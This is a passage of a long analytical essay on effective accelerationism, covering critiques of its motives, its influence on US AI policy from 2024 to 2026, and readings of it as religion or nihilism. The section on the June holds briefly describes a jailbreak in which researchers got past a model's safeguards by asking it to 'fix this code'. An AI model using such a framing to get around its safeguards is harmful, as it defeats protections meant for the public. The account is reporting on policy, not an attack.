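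Brock's concern about consent is more serious. In a market, people with more money have more influence over what companies build, and the people a technology harms may not be its customers. Someone who lives beside a noisy data center can't stop it by refusing to buy a chatbot subscription. This is why Brock wants technology to stay subject to democratic accountability and ethical oversight. An e/acc supporter could answer that voters are often badly informed and that regulators may serve incumbents, but these are reasons to improve democratic control, and removing it would require a much stronger argument.

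### Whether hope and fear both advertise AI

White extends her criticism to people who warn of catastrophe. She argues that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume that immensely powerful AI is close. If people believe that AI may soon kill everyone or cure every disease, they pay less attention to badly paid workers who label data, to biased algorithms, and to artists who lose control of their work, which is convenient for companies. A stronger version of the claim is that predictions of doom are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful.

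The advertising theory is somewhat plausible for company leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and went on selling AI, and investors did not pull out. But warnings are a risky form of advertising because they invite licensing requirements, lawsuits and bans. The pause letter called for laboratories to stop developing the systems they most wanted to sell. The theory also fails to explain the warnings of Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell and wants research halted.

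White's weaker claim about distraction could be right even if everybody is sincere. It assumes that attention to future dangers reduces attention to present ones, which somebody could test by counting news stories or legislative hearings on both before and after the 2023 warnings. White doesn't do this, and she notes that legislators quickly scheduled hearings on AI regulation once the more powerful language models appeared, which suggests that alarm may increase every kind of attention to AI.

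### How much interest explains

Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge would be no weaker or stronger if every e/acc investor acted from greed. A drug company profits when a trial shows that its medicine works, but the medicine may still work. Financial interest matters more when the audience has to take someone's word. If an investor says that a certain rule would destroy small AI companies, legislators should ask for figures, because the investor may know more than they do and has a reason to exaggerate.

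Investors also differ in how much they gain from light regulation. Altman's licensing proposal could have protected OpenAI from small competitors, while Andreessen opposed barriers to startups and open source, and his firm had invested in dozens of AI companies. So if e/acc is an ideology of capital, it serves some capitalists against others, and critics of the large laboratories may sometimes side with it.

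Verdon's business interests only partly align with e/acc. Extropic needs AI companies to keep buying hardware, so a long pause would probably hurt it. But a limit on data centers' energy use, which many accelerationists would hate, could make efficient chips much more valuable. His philosophy doesn't match his product especially well either. He judges civilizations by how much energy they use, but in its 2023 announcement, Extropic promised AI for the whole world without having "to massively scale energy production". He can reconcile the two by arguing that people will do far more computing once it gets cheaper. Still, if he had invented the ideology purely to sell low-power chips, he probably wouldn't have made energy use its highest value.

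He also started without rich supporters. By his own account, which Asparouhova relays, he left his job at a big technology company in disgust, sold his car and moved back in with his parents. He took out a personal loan and bought $100,000 worth of GPUs, which he ran at home. The story is better evidence of commitment to the company than to the philosophy. Someone who only wanted money could have kept the job, but founders often accept early hardship in the hope of becoming rich.

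Other supporters had less at stake. Many of the people in the late-night conversations that led to e/acc were employees of large technology companies, not investors. Many of the technologists e/acc later attracted did not work on AI, so they would not obviously profit from lighter rules on it. Some may have hoped to impress investors, since a tag is easy to add and Tan's incubator chooses which startups to fund. Jezos's promise to make engineers feel like heroes probably attracted many of the rest more than money did.

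### What would separate belief from marketing

People who believe that AI will transform the world are likely to invest in it for that reason, so the fact that e/acc's supporters own shares in AI companies doesn't show that profit shaped their views. Suppose a survey found that 30 percent of AI investors supported e/acc but only 5 percent of other investors did. The survey alone couldn't show whether profit had shaped the AI investors' beliefs or their beliefs had led them to invest.

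If investors took up e/acc's ideas soon after buying AI shares and dropped them after selling, financial interest would be the more likely cause of their support. Andreessen is a difficult case because he was already celebrating software in 2011, long before ChatGPT. But he was a venture capitalist then too, so his opinions since then can't show what he would think if he had nothing to gain.

The most informative cases are those where e/acc's principles would cost a supporter money. For example, an investor who believes in open competition should oppose a license that protects a company he owns, and want its rivals to have access to the same public funds. Private messages and investment memos would also be useful, particularly if they showed that someone who argued for speed in public had admitted serious doubts to colleagues. White and Brock rely on public statements, which show what people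 want others to think and are weak evidence of what they believe.

The evidence on Verdon is mixed. Until December 2023, the public didn't know that the person behind the Jezos account ran Extropic, so he couldn't openly advertise the company there. He spent more than a year building up the movement under that restriction. Within three days after Forbes identified him, Extropic announced its funding in e/acc's vocabulary. The company would have gained from his fame in any case. Briefly's article on its first chip introduces him as the person behind Based Beff Jezos, and few chief executives of startups with a single test chip get that much attention.

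## Influence on US politics, 2024 to 2026

In December 2023, within days of the Forbes article about Verdon, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defense conference that the "move fast and break things" attitude, which she associated with "effective acceleration", was too dangerous for AI. A cabinet member had therefore heard of e/acc about eighteen months after four Twitter accounts invented it.

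In late 2023, e/acc had little visible influence in Washington. That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. By February 2025, a new administration had repealed the order and was telling Europeans to worry less about AI safety. These changes suited e/acc, but they don't show that the movement caused them, because politicians can want fewer AI rules on account of China or their donors without having read any e/acc posts. The case for e/acc's influence therefore depends on who had endorsed the movement, what they said and whom they paid.

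### The fight over SB 1047

In early 2024 accelerationists set up a lobbying group, the Alliance for the Future, led by the podcaster Brian Chau. It campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe.

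The Alliance was close to e/acc in its aims but tiny compared with the bill's other opponents. Andreessen's firm, a16z, fought the bill, and Y Combinator organized a letter from startups. Both had documented links to e/acc, since Andreessen and Tan had endorsed the movement. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, and they could object to a law that might burden a Californian industry without accepting Verdon's ideas about physics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models and not on how people used them.

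### Investors turn to Trump

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. They complained about Biden's approach to AI, but also about his treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. That month, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

After Trump won, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name when commenting on the result, which is direct evidence that some technologists saw the election in e/acc's terms. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, spoke more plainly of removing red tape. Andreessen's case is less clear, because the tax and the cryptocurrency rules gave him enough reason to switch sides.

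### Paris, the appointments and the Action Plan

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. According to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, for most of the following year the administration treated talk of safety as a euphemism for censorship or as an attempt by some companies to hold back their competitors. Vice President JD Vance expressed this view at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, 2026). He also suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves. This is the same as Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, but Vance, a former venture capitalist, could have picked it up from many people.

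Several of Trump's appointees had closer ties to e/acc's admirers:

| Official | Post | Connection with e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 | A venture capitalist with similar views on regulation |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI policy | Former partner at a16z |
| Jim O'Neill | Deputy health secretary from 2025 | Asparouhova lists him among people whose attention e/acc had caught |
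| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Former managing partner at a16z |

O'Neill has the most direct connection to the movement, but his job had little to do with the most powerful AI models. Krishnan and Kupor came from Andreessen's firm, a16z, which is good evidence that the firm had access to the government but weaker evidence that e/acc did.

In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which contained more than 100 directives, and Trump signed three executive orders alongside it (Mondaq, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). One order sped up permits for data centers and offered developers loans, grants and tax incentives. Another promoted exports of American AI. The third told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of accuracy and "ideological neutrality".

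An e/acc supporter would like the permits and could tolerate the exports. The neutrality order would be harder to accept because it let officials use the government's purchasing power to influence models' output. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that governments would do this once they could.

### Overriding the states

With few federal rules left to repeal, the industry turned to state laws and sought preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bipartisan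 draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws appeared around the start of June 2026.

E/acc's own theory is a poor argument for preemption. The *Notes* welcome competition among many small states, and fifty states with fifty AI laws are much closer to that than one national rule is. Companies want one rule for the simpler reason that complying with fifty is expensive.

The same campaign produced the best-documented payments from e/acc's admirers. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports a single, light federal framework for AI. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network raised $125 million in 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR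 NEWS, 2026) lists the largest named donors: Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with his wife. Joe Lonsdale also contributed.

Two of the donors, Andreessen and Lonsdale, had publicly praised e/acc. But the network copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, and it supported candidates of both parties through separate Democratic and Republican branches. Its donors could support preemption even if they disagreed about the future of consciousness.

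### The order Trump almost didn't sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve were alarmed enough to call an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. White House officials drafted an order that invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

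The Washington Post attributed Trump's decision to pull the order to phone calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Meta denied this and said their conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* Sacks's role is better established. He had first indicated that he could accept the draft, The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports, but the night before the ceremony he began to worry that a voluntary review would become mandatory in practice and that future administrations would abuse it.

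Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Sacks also dismissed the order as what "doomers" wanted, while The Decoder attributes the remark to an unnamed official who spoke to Axios. Sacks did use the word that month, when he complained on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. "Doomer" is one of e/acc's favorite insults, but its use in a White House dispute is weak evidence of the movement's influence, because by 2026 people throughout the technology industry used the word.

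Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the review from 90 days to 30 and stated that nothing in it authorized compulsory licensing. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites an Axios source who said Sacks had helped secure the shorter review and the licensing clause. Sacks had left his White House post by then, but he co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

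This is the clearest case of an investor with accelerationist views changing a federal policy, but the reported arguments were about China and government overreach. The industry was also divided, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported the 90-day version. Sacks got only part of what he wanted, because the government still gained a role in evaluating frontier models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this as the administration's first direct role of this kind.

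### The June holds

The administration went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone three days after Fable's public release, as Mowshowitz recounts in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*.

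The cause seems to have been a jailbreak. According to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Fable #6*, researchers at Amazon found that they could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to "fix this code", and they alerted the White House. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It then trained its filters to refuse Amazon's request more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June.

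Meanwhile, officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period, and he told the government that this was not his preferred long-term arrangement. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim considered this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. Andreessen had suspected the large laboratories of wanting licenses to keep out rivals, but now the president he had endorsed was imposing something like a license.

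In July 404 Media argued that Trump had turned out to be a "decel president", and mocked effective accelerationists for harming their own cause. The criticism is fair about the release of models but not about their development. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who pointed out that the laboratories could keep training as fast as before, so the gap between their internal models and the public's would widen. By e/acc's standards this may be worse than a general slowdown, because Jezos began the movement in 2022 with a complaint about gatekeepers, and the June policy gave officials and a few chosen customers access to systems that nobody else could use.

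Accelerationists and their allies did not react as one group:

- Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) accused venture capitalists of staying calm about controls that they would have denounced under Biden.
- Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan before leaving the White House in 2025, called the Fable order "simply cartoonish". In Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* he asks people to imagine the outcry if a President Kamala Harris had done the same to Musk's chatbot, Grok. That June he joined OpenAI.
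- Jason Calacanis, an investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks, sided with the government. He compared Anthropic's model to a machine gun that nobody could safely hand out to everyone.

In July, weeks after the holds, Verdon welcomed the Commerce Department's offer to invest in his company, Extropic. The offer is a documented financial tie between the government and e/acc's founder, but it isn't evidence that he bought influence, because the money would go to him.

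### Effective altruism as an official enemy

In September, the administration again favored speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that spread widely, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Musk of SpaceX called for the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Sacks told an interviewer that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

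On 16 September an X account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) opens with this post. The post trolled effective altruists, as e/acc had been created to do.

The post sounds very much like e/acc, but it had more immediate causes. The New York Post had just run a story connecting Amodei and other critics with effective altruism, and the Pentagon had been in a contract dispute with Anthropic since before Mythos came out. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on AI safety. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also back the people warning about AI.

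Trump's own position differed from e/acc's. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The founders of e/acc deeply distrust hierarchies, so a system that relies on one man's intelligence conflicts sharply with their views.

### The accord and its auditors

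On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

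The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. A few days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its other leaders include Kupor, the former a16z partner. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

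Self-policing resembles what Verdon asked for in 2023, but without the legal liability that was supposed to make it work. The accord contains no penalty. It also commits six of the largest companies to meeting regularly to set industry standards, which anyone worried about regulatory capture should dislike.

### The November midterms

Leading the Future's most famous victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the network spent $8 million to defeat him. It reports that Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to help him. Since Public First spent almost twice as much, money alone can't explain his defeat.

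The victory had drawbacks besides the money spent. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis as reported by HR NEWS.

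In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, or 85 percent, with two races still uncalled. Public First won 10 of 17, or 59 percent. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future imitated. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and then advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White calculates that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates.

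One of those losing candidates was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into her race, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the campaign, mainly to Republicans, but Democrats won the House. Wiener, whose California bill the accelerationists had helped defeat in 2024, won a House seat.

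Some of the winners were not reliable allies. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him.

The election was not a vote on acceleration, since Republicans were losing ground for many reasons. Two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. But in the autumn the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to voters, roughly level with crime, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Leading the Future may not need popular support. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a minority of friendly senators can block it.

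### China, lobbying and security

It is hard to tell how much e/acc influenced most of the policies of 2025, because they have other possible explanations. Fear of China, lobbying by AI companies and belief in e/acc could each explain the repeal of Biden's order. These explanations are easier to compare on issues where the three motives would lead to different policies.

Loans and grants for data centers are one such case. A strict believer in free markets should oppose them, but they make sense to a government that thinks it is in a race with China, and to the companies that receive them. Ordinary lobbying best explains the change from 90 days to 30 in the June order, since companies had asked for 14 and security officials had wanted 90. Only a concern about security explains the holds on Fable and GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like"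 capability, and the Fable order specifically excluded foreigners.

Rivalry with China can therefore justify restrictions as easily as acceleration. In 2025 the administration treated it as a reason to leave American companies alone, and in June 2026 as a reason to stop them from selling their best products abroad. An administration committed to acceleration for its own sake would have resisted this change, but this one made it within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do.

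E/acc more plausibly influenced investors than officials. It gave people like Andreessen and Lonsdale a way to describe deregulation as a moral cause, and some of them later paid for campaigns and sent colleagues into government. But a16z would have wanted light rules for its startups, friendlier treatment of cryptocurrency and lower taxes even without e/acc. The movement probably made its rich supporters more enthusiastic, and perhaps more confident that engineers would support them. It's much harder to find a law or executive order that would have been different without it.

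## Readings of e/acc as a religion or as nihilism

Many critics of e/acc focus more on what kind of belief it is than on its effect on policy. Some call it a religion, others call it nihilism, and a few call it both. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) calls AI accelerationism a religion in its title and says the ideology behind AI development "openly devalues human life". The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes Land's accelerationism as both "quasi-occult" and a "nihilist version" of Extropianism. The combination is odd because a religion usually holds something sacred, while a nihilist thinks nothing has value.

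### Saints, creeds and a thermodynamic god

The founders supplied some of the evidence for the religious reading. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* ask people to follow the "will of the universe" and to have faith in the process by which societies adapt. Jezos went further in a post about a "thermodynamic god", which he credited with creating us. Reason spent about five minutes of its 2024 interview with Verdon on that phrase.

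Marc Andreessen writes in his manifesto that he is "here to bring the good news", the literal meaning of "gospel". He calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would make gold, and he refers to "fallen humanity". In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and compared it to the Nicene Creed, a statement of faith that many churches still recite. Andreessen thinks his opponents are captive to bad ideas, and he promises to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". He seeks to convert them rather than punish them, though some e/acc supporters use "decel" much as a believer might use "heretic".

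Some of the evidence for reading e/acc as a religion is weak. "Patron saint" is an ordinary figure of speech, and many Americans have put up lawn signs listing their household's beliefs. Some of what Andreessen writes also fits poorly with the religious reading. He says the best moral defense of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He also says abundance leaves room for religion, which a rival faith would be unlikely to say.

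Farrell finds a precedent in Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago. Isaac Newton would be its chief saint, and a 21-member Council of Newton would direct the sciences. Hayek later mocked this "religion of the engineers", yet Andreessen now names Hayek as one of his own saints. The comparison with Saint-Simon is a little unfair to Andreessen, who dislikes councils of experts as much as Hayek did.

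### Belief in something superhuman

Whether e/acc is a religion depends on the definition. Some scholars define religion as belief in gods, spirits or something else sacred or superhuman. Others define it by what a group does for its members, such as giving them meaning, rituals and company.

In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, cites the religion scholar Robert Orsi, who says that people have always been "in relationship" with gods, angels and devils. Epstein also gives a literal example of an AI religion. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future for the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund, then announced a revival in 2023 with what he said were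 a couple of thousand people. The founders of e/acc have not started anything similar. Their thermodynamic god is a tendency of matter that can't respond to people, and nobody seems to pray to it or fear its anger.

Land comes closer to having a god in Gnon, whose name is a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God". Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) says that Gnon commands creatures to be smart and healthy and punishes them with the consequences of failure, and it calls this "outright theology". The *Notes* never mention Gnon, but they also treat a natural process as something people ought to obey, which gives it a moral authority that the laws of physics don't have.

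Still, Verdon is more willing to compromise on acceleration than believers usually are on what they hold sacred. In his debate with Leahy, he accepted that some technologies might have to be banned, and he told Fridman that the best course is somewhere in the middle.

E/acc's supporters also expect superhuman AI, but so do many people who fear it. Unlike a belief about heaven, this forecast can be proved wrong during the believer's lifetime.

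The scholar of religion Robert Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, traces the promise of salvation through technology to Christian theology and its vision of a transformed cosmos. He uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for futurists such as Moravec, who expect robots and AI to bring a kind of paradise. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot adds that in these stories, as in many Jewish and Christian ones, upheaval must come before paradise. The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, also sees a narrative of "doom and renewal" among the technology elite and discusses Andreessen's manifesto as part of it.

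E/acc predicts renewal but very little doom. Andreessen expects a continuous upward spiral and says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". The closest thing to damnation in his manifesto is stagnation, because he thinks societies, like sharks, "grow or die".

Torres makes a broader comparison in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), arguing that the TESCREAL ideologies, in which they include e/acc, promise immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". This description fits the Extropians much better than e/acc. E/acc's founders do want to settle space, but the *Notes* contain no promise of longer life, and Verdon told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective thing.

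### Nightclubs, badges and the word "cult"

E/acc looks more religious when judged by what it does for its members. In *The Automation Race*, Kevin Roose describes a Monday night in November 2023 when hundreds of AI enthusiasts packed a three-story nightclub in San Francisco and danced to a set by Grimes near a big banner with the word "Accelerate". Supporters also had a badge for their profiles, a common enemy, and Jezos's promise that engineers would be heroes.

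But a football club gives its fans most of these things too, and calling football a religion explains little about it. Epstein makes the more specific argument that technology culture keeps reusing religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. E/acc offers less to people who are afraid of death than Extropianism did, because the consciousness it wants to spread may not be their own. It also has no weddings, funerals or weekly services.

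In October 2023 the technology site The Information used the words "It's a Cult" in a headline about e/acc. Timnit Gebru had already complained of its supporters' "fanaticism + god complex", as The New Atlantis reports. Both descriptions suit the tone of the posts, but "cult" usually means a group whose leader demands obedience, cuts members off from their families and punishes anyone who leaves. Swarthy seems to have drifted away from the movement unpunished, and Garry Tan could contradict its founders about the future of humanity and keep his e/acc tag.

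The other side of the AI debate has a closer community, with stronger ties than a shared profile tag creates. Its members socialize even when they disagree badly. Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist scene around San Francisco, told Religion News Service about parties where roughly half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct.

### The argument that e/acc values nobody

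In late 2023 Business Insider described e/acc as close to a "nihilistic, even reckless" approach to AI, in a passage that Language Log quotes. Religion News Service found stronger evidence on an early e/acc website, which stated, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." This is blunter than the *Notes*, which deny only a particular allegiance to biology. The charge can be set out in four steps:

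1. E/acc judges a civilization by how much energy it uses and how much intelligence it contains.
2. Neither quantity depends on who uses the energy or does the thinking.
3. So if a machine replaces a person and both quantities rise, the world has improved.
4. This is true of every person, so e/acc gives no reason to care about any particular one.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a single rack of AI chips can draw 100,000. Judged only by energy use, such a rack would count as much as a thousand human bodies.

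Effective altruists who care only about total happiness have a milder version of this problem, because happiness requires somebody to feel it and energy use doesn't require anybody. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that it treats people as containers for happiness, since replacing one person with another who is equally happy leaves the total unchanged.

It would be more accurate to accuse e/acc of indifference to people, which is still a serious charge, than of nihilism, because someone who values growth does value something.

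Verdon told Fridman that consciousness is precious, which would rule out replacing people with machines that feel nothing. But the argument still works, since a conscious machine could replace a conscious person. To answer it, e/acc's founders would have to say that someone who dies loses something a newcomer can't make up for. The *Notes* don't say this, and the founders couldn't derive it from physics.

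The argument fails against Andreessen because he rejects its first step. He wants more energy so that there can be more people with better lives. He hopes the world's population will grow to 50 billion or more, says he believes in humanity "individually and collectively", and accuses his opponents of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and less energy. One could object that he calls people "the ultimate resource", and resources are things to use. In his manifesto, more people produce more ideas, which lead to more abundance and then to more people, so the purpose of the process isn't obvious. His answer, that abundance lets people choose for themselves how to live, is conventionally liberal and not nihilistic.

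Andreessen also treats building as a cure for nihilism. One of the enemies he names is Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable creature who has stopped longing for anything. Erik Davis, in Burning Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (2025), agrees with Nietzsche that nihilism is modernity's weak point. He thinks the sharper techno-libertarians respond to it by creating new values and remaking humanity. Building gives many people a purpose, but people who make something harmful, such as nerve gas, might find just as much purpose in their work.

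How well the charge fits therefore depends on the supporter. The Palladium essayist who asked accelerationists about the dangers of AI kept meeting two camps. Naive optimists said technology had always been good, and often didn't seem curious about whether this was true. "Honest extinctionists" expected AI to replace humans and thought people should accept it. The charge applies to the extinctionists, who are probably a minority, judging by the surveys Mowshowitz mentioned.

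### Devotion that leaves no room for people

The religious and nihilist readings are compatible if someone worships one thing so completely that people stop mattering. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan finds this pattern throughout Christian history. He notes that the Greek word for "perfect" is related to a word for "end" and to one that can mean "die". He calls the Brethren of the Free Spirit, a group of medieval radicals, "the spiritual accelerationists of their day". They believed they could embody God, and since no moral rule binds God, they concluded that they should throw off moral rules too.

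His closest parallel to e/acc is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who saw the history of the cosmos as an unstoppable rise toward more powerful forms of intelligence. Teilhard wrote that completing this rise would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He thought the universe had a purpose, so he wasn't a nihilist in the usual sense, but his idea of that purpose left no lasting place for humans.

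This combined reading fits Land, the "thermodynamic god" post and the most post-humanist lines in the *Notes*. Even on this reading, the claim that e/acc values nothing at all is wrong, and the reading is hard to apply to Tan, who says he wants abundance for humans. In October 2024 Tan hosted Code & Cosmos, a San Francisco gathering sponsored by a Christian nonprofit that reaches out to people in technology. Davis had expected techno-libertarians and conservative Christians to clash, but by March 2025 he saw them converging. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who said at an earlier event held by the same group that Christians should fault transhumanism for not going far enough, because it transforms bodies but not souls.

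Hosting an event doesn't show what Tan believes. But Davis reports more interest in Christianity among technologists, and one would expect less if e/acc served as their religion.

### Jokes, ancestry and the other side's "cult"

Moynihan suspects that some accelerationists who welcome the end of humanity mainly want notoriety. Jezos has played with the idea of e/acc as a religion. At various times he has called it "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality", "a memetic optimism virus" and "not a cult". In February 2024, Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* included a segment labeled "The e/acc Religion?"

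However, a joke can become serious. Verdon once ran a side business in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, that began as an April Fools' prank and then made money. He called it "meta-ironic" at first and "post-ironic" later.

Nobody can measure how sincere Jezos is, so it is more useful to ask whether e/acc's arguments need the religious language. Dropping the thermodynamic god would not weaken them, but "faith" is harder to remove. Without it, the founders would need evidence that a society too complex to predict will adapt well if left alone, including evidence about technologies as dangerous as their opponents think AI is.

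Even if e/acc were sincerely religious, that wouldn't make its beliefs false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Observations eventually supported it. Moynihan describes a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the idea was only Christian hope in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that it developed because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and people began to feel that they were making their own history. He added that people then stretched the idea too far, using it to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as where all of history is heading. E/acc does much the same when it moves from arguing that growth is beneficial to claiming that growth is the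 will of the universe.

Scholars of religion are often less interested in exposing believers than critics like Torres are. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Beth Singler explain in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) that ethnographers "bracket off" the question of whether beliefs are true and study where they come from and who shares them. Singler has used this method with transhumanists and new religious movements. In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), Suzanne van Geuns criticizes Torres for using "secular religion" to arouse suspicion. For her, the term is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to places where people expect a better age to begin. She looks for the moment when believers recast the past as preparation for what comes next. The *Notes* do this when they compare loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes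 around the Earth.

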